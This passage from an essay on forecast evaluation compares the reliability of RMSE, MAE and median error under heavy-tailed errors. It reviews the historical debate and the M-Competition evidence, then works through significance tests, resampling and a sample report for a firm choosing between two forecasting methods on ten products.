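$$\text{MSE: } \frac{E[e^4]-\left(E[e^2]\right)^2}{n}, \qquad \text{MAE: } \frac{E[e^2]-\left(E\lvert e\rvert\right)^2}{n}, \qquad \text{MdAE: } \approx\frac{1}{4n f(m)^2}$$

where $f(m)$ is the density of the absolute errors at their median $m$. The long-run averages of $e^2$ and $e^4$ are the second and fourth moments. If a distribution has heavy enough tails, these averages are infinite, because ever larger errors keep pushing them up. The usual standard error of an MSE therefore needs a finite fourth moment and that of an MAE a finite second moment. The median needs neither, only a reasonable density of errors around it.

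Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, give the same conditions for the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation, which are closely related to RMSE and MAE. The next table uses their formulas to show how many independent errors it takes to get a standard error equal to 5% of the measure. All distributions are symmetric around zero, and a dash means the usual standard error doesn't exist.

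| Distribution of the errors | RMSE | MAE | MdAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 | 228 | 544 |
| Laplace | 500 | 400 | 833 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 800 | 340 | 600 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | – | 587 | 645 |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | – | – | 711 |

The median needs the fewest forecast errors only in the last row. With 3 degrees of freedom, the MSE still converges to its long-run value, but halving its typical distance from that value takes about eight times as much data instead of the usual four.

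Comparing two methods on the same outcomes requires weaker conditions, because much of the variation cancels. If their forecasts never differ by more than 10 tonnes, the difference in their absolute errors has a finite variance however extreme the outcomes are, and the difference in their squared errors has one as long as the errors have a finite second moment. The stricter conditions matter when an analyst compares scores from different periods or different data.

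### Eddington, Fisher and Tukey

The argument over which measure is more reliable began in astronomy. In *Stellar Movements*, Eddington (1914) preferred absolute velocities to squared ones for studying the motions of stars, because squaring exaggerates the effect of a few exceptional velocities. He also recommended absolute values for observational errors. In a footnote, he acknowledged that this contradicted the advice in most textbooks, but said it "can be shown to be true".

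Fisher (1920), in *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation*, argued instead for the standard deviation. For strictly normal data, the mean absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation, so it needs about 114 observations to match the precision of 100. Eddington replied in a footnote to that paper that real observations include outliers.

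In 1960, the statistician John Tukey calculated how few outliers it takes to make the mean absolute deviation a more efficient estimate of spread than the standard deviation. He mixed normal observations with a small share from a normal distribution three times as wide, and put the break-even share at 0.8%. That figure was too high. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gives 0.18%, and Gerstenberger and Vogel calculate 0.175%, so fewer than two contaminating values in a thousand are enough. Most of those values aren't conspicuous, since about two-thirds of them lie within three of the main distribution's standard deviations from its mean. At 0.8% contamination, the mean absolute deviation is already 35% more efficient, and at 5% it is about twice as efficient.

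Real data often have far more contamination than that. Hampel collected reports of mistakes in industrial, medical and scientific data and concluded that 5–10% wrong values were typical. He also cites an analysis by Jeffreys in which even careful measurements had tails like those of a t distribution with 5 to 9 degrees of freedom. The mean absolute deviation is more efficient than the standard deviation for any t distribution with up to 15 degrees of freedom. These data were measurements rather than forecast errors, but there is no obvious reason to expect forecast errors to be closer to normal.

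Tukey's result supports MAE when two methods' errors have the same symmetric shape and differ only in scale. Both measures then rank the methods the same way given enough data, and the more efficient measure needs less of it. The result doesn't help the firm choose between A and B, because their errors differ in shape. If A's failure rate is between 3.0% and 11.1%, RMSE and MAE will rank the two methods differently however much data the firm collects.

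### Forecasts of fat-tailed quantities

For some quantities, even very large samples may be too small. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argued this about forecasts of pandemic deaths. In a fat-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a large value $x$ falls roughly like $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the tail exponent, and only moments of order below $\alpha$ are finite. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the mean doesn't exist, so sample averages can't converge to it. If $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, the mean exists, but sample averages can approach it extremely slowly. For $\alpha$ of about 1.13, Taleb and colleagues estimated that it would take $10^{14}$ observations to match the reliability of an average of 30 normal observations.

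Their rule of thumb is to treat any variable with $\alpha$ up to 2.5 as impossible to forecast in practice, and they cite an estimate of $\alpha$ below 1 for pandemic deaths. They recommend studying the tail itself instead of forecasting a single number. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, repeats the rule of thumb in a subsection that Cirillo wrote, so it isn't independent support.

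The argument is strong against forecasts of the mean and against ranking them by MSE, but weaker against forecasts of the median. Every distribution has a median, and an analyst can compare two median forecasts by absolute error even when the mean is infinite, because the difference in their errors can't exceed the gap between the forecasts. But a good median forecast gives very little information about the size of a catastrophe, which is what Taleb and colleagues care about.

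Taleb and colleagues also criticised forecasting tournaments, in which people estimate the probabilities of events and the organisers score them with measures such as the Brier score. The Brier score for a single event can't exceed 1, so no one event can dominate the average. They accept that the score suits yes-or-no events, but object that a small error in a probability can mean a large error in the expected loss. If an event would reduce sales by 1,000 tonnes, raising its probability from 1% to 2% doubles the expected loss from 10 tonnes to 20. Yet a forecaster who reports 1% when the true probability is 2% has an expected Brier score only 0.0001 worse than one who reports 2%.

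Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were never meant to assess extreme risks. The tournament questions had answers in the near future, and question writers judged the chance of each event to be between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues accept that training may help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows where it stops helping. But they argue that society can't prepare for every imaginable disaster, so choosing which to prepare for depends on probability judgments, even if nobody states them.

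That reply seems right about the purpose of the tournaments, but it doesn't solve the statistical problem. For rare disasters, Tetlock and colleagues suggest forecasting whole distributions and using scores such as the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. That penalty has no upper limit, so a single event can again decide the ranking.

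### How well rankings agreed across samples

The most direct way to test whether a ranking holds is to repeat the comparison on other series. Armstrong and Collopy did this with 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-Competition. They split the annual series into five subsamples of 18, and the quarterly series into five subsamples of 20 or 21. Within each subsample, they used six measures to rank the forecasting methods, of which there were 11 for annual data and 13 for quarterly. They then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of subsamples. A correlation of 1 means two subsamples gave the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

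| Measure | 1 quarter ahead | 8 quarters ahead | 1 year ahead | 6 years ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent Better | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Median relative error | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean of relative errors | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Mean percentage error (MAPE) | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Median percentage error (MdAPE) | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
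| RMSE | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

RMSE did worst on average, but it was the only unscaled measure, so squaring may not be the reason. It did better than MAPE for forecasts six years ahead.

The median didn't reliably beat the mean. Armstrong and Collopy were surprised that MdAPE gave less consistent rankings than MAPE, 0.40 against 0.50. This may be because a median of about 20 errors is itself noisy. With relative errors, the median did slightly better than the geometric mean.

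Armstrong and Collopy also estimated how many series each measure needs to match the statistical significance of Percent Better on 18 annual series, one year ahead. Their answers were 18 for the geometric mean of relative errors, 19 for the median relative error, 49 for MAPE, 55 for MdAPE and 170 for RMSE. People could easily take the last figure as a rule for sample sizes, but the calculation behind it is doubtful. It uses the formula

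$$Z = r_s\sqrt{N-1}$$

which tests whether a rank correlation $r_s$ could be due to chance. In that formula, $N$ is the number of things ranked, which here is 11 methods. Armstrong and Collopy used the number of series instead. The ordering of the measures still follows from the correlations, but the figure of 170 isn't a sound estimate of how many series RMSE needs.

A measure can rank methods consistently without ranking them accurately. Ranking the methods alphabetically, for example, would give a correlation of 1 in every column. Percent Better was the most consistent measure, partly because it ignores the size of the errors, but only RMSE's rankings agreed less with the average ranking over all six measures.

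The measures agreed better on larger samples. For one-year-ahead forecasts, the average correlation between the rankings from different measures was 0.34 with 18 series and 0.68 with all 90. The correlation between RMSE and the median relative error rose from −0.31 to 0.79. Much of the disagreement between measures in small comparisons is therefore probably noise, and collecting more series may help more than looking for a better measure.

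### Four tests on the ten products

The firm can't easily find another 80 products, but it can test the results it has. A paired t-test divides the average difference between two methods by its standard error. A sign test only counts how many products each method forecasts better. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test falls between them, since it uses the ranks of the differences but not their sizes.

| Test | Result | Hypothesis that the test tries to reject |
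|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test on squared errors | $t = 0.70$, $p = 0.50$ | The methods have the same expected squared error |
| Paired t-test on absolute errors | $t = -0.11$, $p = 0.91$ | The methods have the same expected absolute error |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | $p = 0.09$ | The differences are symmetric around zero |
| Sign test | $p = 0.02$, favouring A | Each method is equally likely to win on a product |

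These results are consistent. The sign test indicates that A probably wins on most products, and the t-tests don't show which method has the lower average cost. A manager who wants to know which method costs less shouldn't rely on the sign test, because its result would be the same if A had missed the tenth product by 20,000 tonnes.

The t-test isn't much better at detecting a rare disaster. If A beats B by $a$ on nine products and loses by $D$ on the tenth, the statistic is

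$$t = \frac{D-9a}{D+a}$$

This is always below 1, however large $D$ is, because a larger miss increases the standard error along with the average. With ten products, $t$ has to exceed 2.26 to be significant at the 5% level, and it can't do so in B's favour unless A does worse than B on at least four products. So a result that isn't significant is no evidence that A is safe.

### Resampling the products

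An analyst can also use the bootstrap, which means drawing ten products at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and recalculating the measures each time, over many draws. In this example, the result of each draw depends only on how often it includes the tenth product.

| Copies of the tenth product | Share of draws | RMSE | MAE | GMAE | MdAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | A | A | A | A |
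| 1 | 39% | B | A | A | A |
| 2 or 3 | 25% | B | B | A | A |
| 4 | 1% | B | B | B | A |
| 5 or more | 0.2% | B | B | B | B |

A ranks first on RMSE in 35% of draws, on MAE in 74%, and on the geometric mean and the median in about 99% or more. These percentages show how much each ranking depends on which of these ten products are in the sample, not how likely A is to be the better method. Resampling can't produce a failure worse than 20 tonnes, or one on a product that A has so far forecast well.

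Shchur and colleagues use the same idea in fev-bench. They resample the 100 tasks 1,000 times to calculate 95% intervals for how often one model beats another and how much it reduces the error, using a geometric mean. On the ten products, the interval for A's win rate against B is 70% to 100%, and the interval for its reduction in error is 0.2% to 50%. By this standard, A is significantly better on both measures. But if A had missed the tenth product by 21 tonnes instead of 20, the second interval would include zero.

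Resampling products also assumes that they represent some larger group. In the commentaries printed with Armstrong and Collopy's 1992 reply, Thompson objected that the M-Competition series were not a random sample, so formal inference applied only to those series. Collopy and Armstrong answered that forecasting research would have little point if nobody could generalise from it, and that their conclusions about forecasting methods had held up on four other data sets. Such repeated results are better support than a small p-value from a single collection. The firm's task is easier if it only wants to forecast the same ten products again, but it then needs forecasts from more months rather than more products. Chatfield and Fildes both warned against relying on forecasts from a single date.

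### Errors that are correlated over time

When forecasts come from several months, successive errors are often related. If the firm forecasts three months ahead every month, the forecasts made in January and February share two months of unexpected events. Their errors therefore tend to be similar, and 24 such forecasts contain less information than 24 independent ones.

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test for this situation in 1995. It starts from the difference $d_t$ between the two methods' squared or absolute errors in each period. For forecasts $h$ periods ahead over $T$ periods, the statistic is

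$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is their covariance $k$ periods apart. Without the covariances, this is essentially a paired t-test. If the correlation is 2/3 between neighbouring months and 1/3 between months two apart, the term in brackets triples. An apparently significant value of 2.5 then drops to 1.44. A common correction for small samples lowers it further, to 1.29.

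The test allows for correlation, but it can't account for rare failures that are missing from the record. Suppose A fails in 5% of months, independently. B then has the lower MSE in the long run, at 16 against 23.8 for A. But 29% of two-year records contain no failure. In those records A beats B by the same margin every month, so A will be significantly better on squared errors under any reasonable test. The test is supposed to favour the wrong method in at most about 5% of cases. When a record does include one failure, the standard error becomes so large that the test usually finds no significant difference.

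Before relying on a significant result, the analyst should check whether the record is long enough to include the rare events that matter. The test also assumes that the average difference between the methods is stable, which is doubtful if the record covers a pandemic or another abrupt change. It is better to report such periods separately than to summarise the whole record with one p-value.

If all ten products tend to have bad months together, resampling products as if they were independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The analyst can instead resample whole months, keeping all ten products together, or blocks of several months if the errors are also correlated over time.

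### One measure or many

Different measures and tests can favour different methods, so analysts have to decide how many to report. In the same 1992 commentaries, Winkler and Murphy argued that no single measure can describe a forecasting method. They wanted analysts to start from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, and to use summary measures only to describe parts of it. For example, an analyst could check whether sales average 100 tonnes when the forecast is 100. They were not proposing that analysts add MAE and a percentage error to MSE, because all three are meant to measure the same thing.

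Collopy and Armstrong doubted that more information would lead to better decisions. Over three years of developing their own forecasting rules, they had made about 500 runs and examined six error measures, which left them with several thousand summary statistics to compare. They also warned that people given many measures may pick the ones that support what they already believe, and said this had happened in the debate over the M-Competition. They recommended choosing measures in advance and justifying the choice. Fildes agreed about choosing in advance, and added that disagreement between two otherwise sound measures is worth reporting.

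Hodson objects to the common practice of printing RMSE and MAE side by side and leaving readers to decide between them. If the evidence about the error distribution clearly favours one, he considers the other unnecessary and potentially confusing. That makes sense for choosing the most likely model, but for the ten products the disagreement between the two measures is the most useful finding because it points to A's failure on the tenth. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, reports that Tukey advised routinely using classical and robust methods side by side and worrying only when they differ enough to matter, but then thinking hard.

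Collopy and Armstrong have the better argument about how to decide between methods, because choosing one main measure in advance stops the analyst from picking whichever measure gives the preferred result. Choosing the tests in advance matters too, since an analyst who prefers A could otherwise report only the sign test. With 13 equally good methods there are 78 pairs to compare, and about four will look significantly different at the 5% level by chance. Winkler and Murphy have the better argument about what to publish, because publishing every forecast and outcome now takes almost no effort and lets readers with other needs calculate whatever they want.

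### A report on the ten products

The firm's report could be short. This version assumes that each tonne of forecast error costs about the same, however large the miss, and that the tenth product's sales record is correct.

> We compared methods A and B on one month's sales of ten products. Before calculating any errors, we chose MAE as the main measure, because each tonne of error costs us about the same, and RMSE as a check for large misses. A had the lower MAE (3.8 tonnes against 4.0), but the difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (paired t-test, p = 0.91). B had the lower RMSE (4.0 tonnes against 6.6). A was more accurate on nine products but missed product 10 by 20 tonnes, while B's largest error was 4 tonnes. Without product 10, A would have had the lower MAE and RMSE, but we found no mistake in the sales record and kept the product in. If A's other errors stay near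 2 tonnes, it has the lower MAE only if it misses this badly in fewer than one forecast in nine, and ten forecasts are too few to show whether it does. We will keep using B for now, because another large miss would far outweigh A's lead of 0.2 tonnes per product. We will run A alongside B for four more months, which will give us 50 forecasts from each method. If A's large misses are all on product 10, we will use B for that product and A for the other nine. The attached file contains all the forecasts and sales figures.
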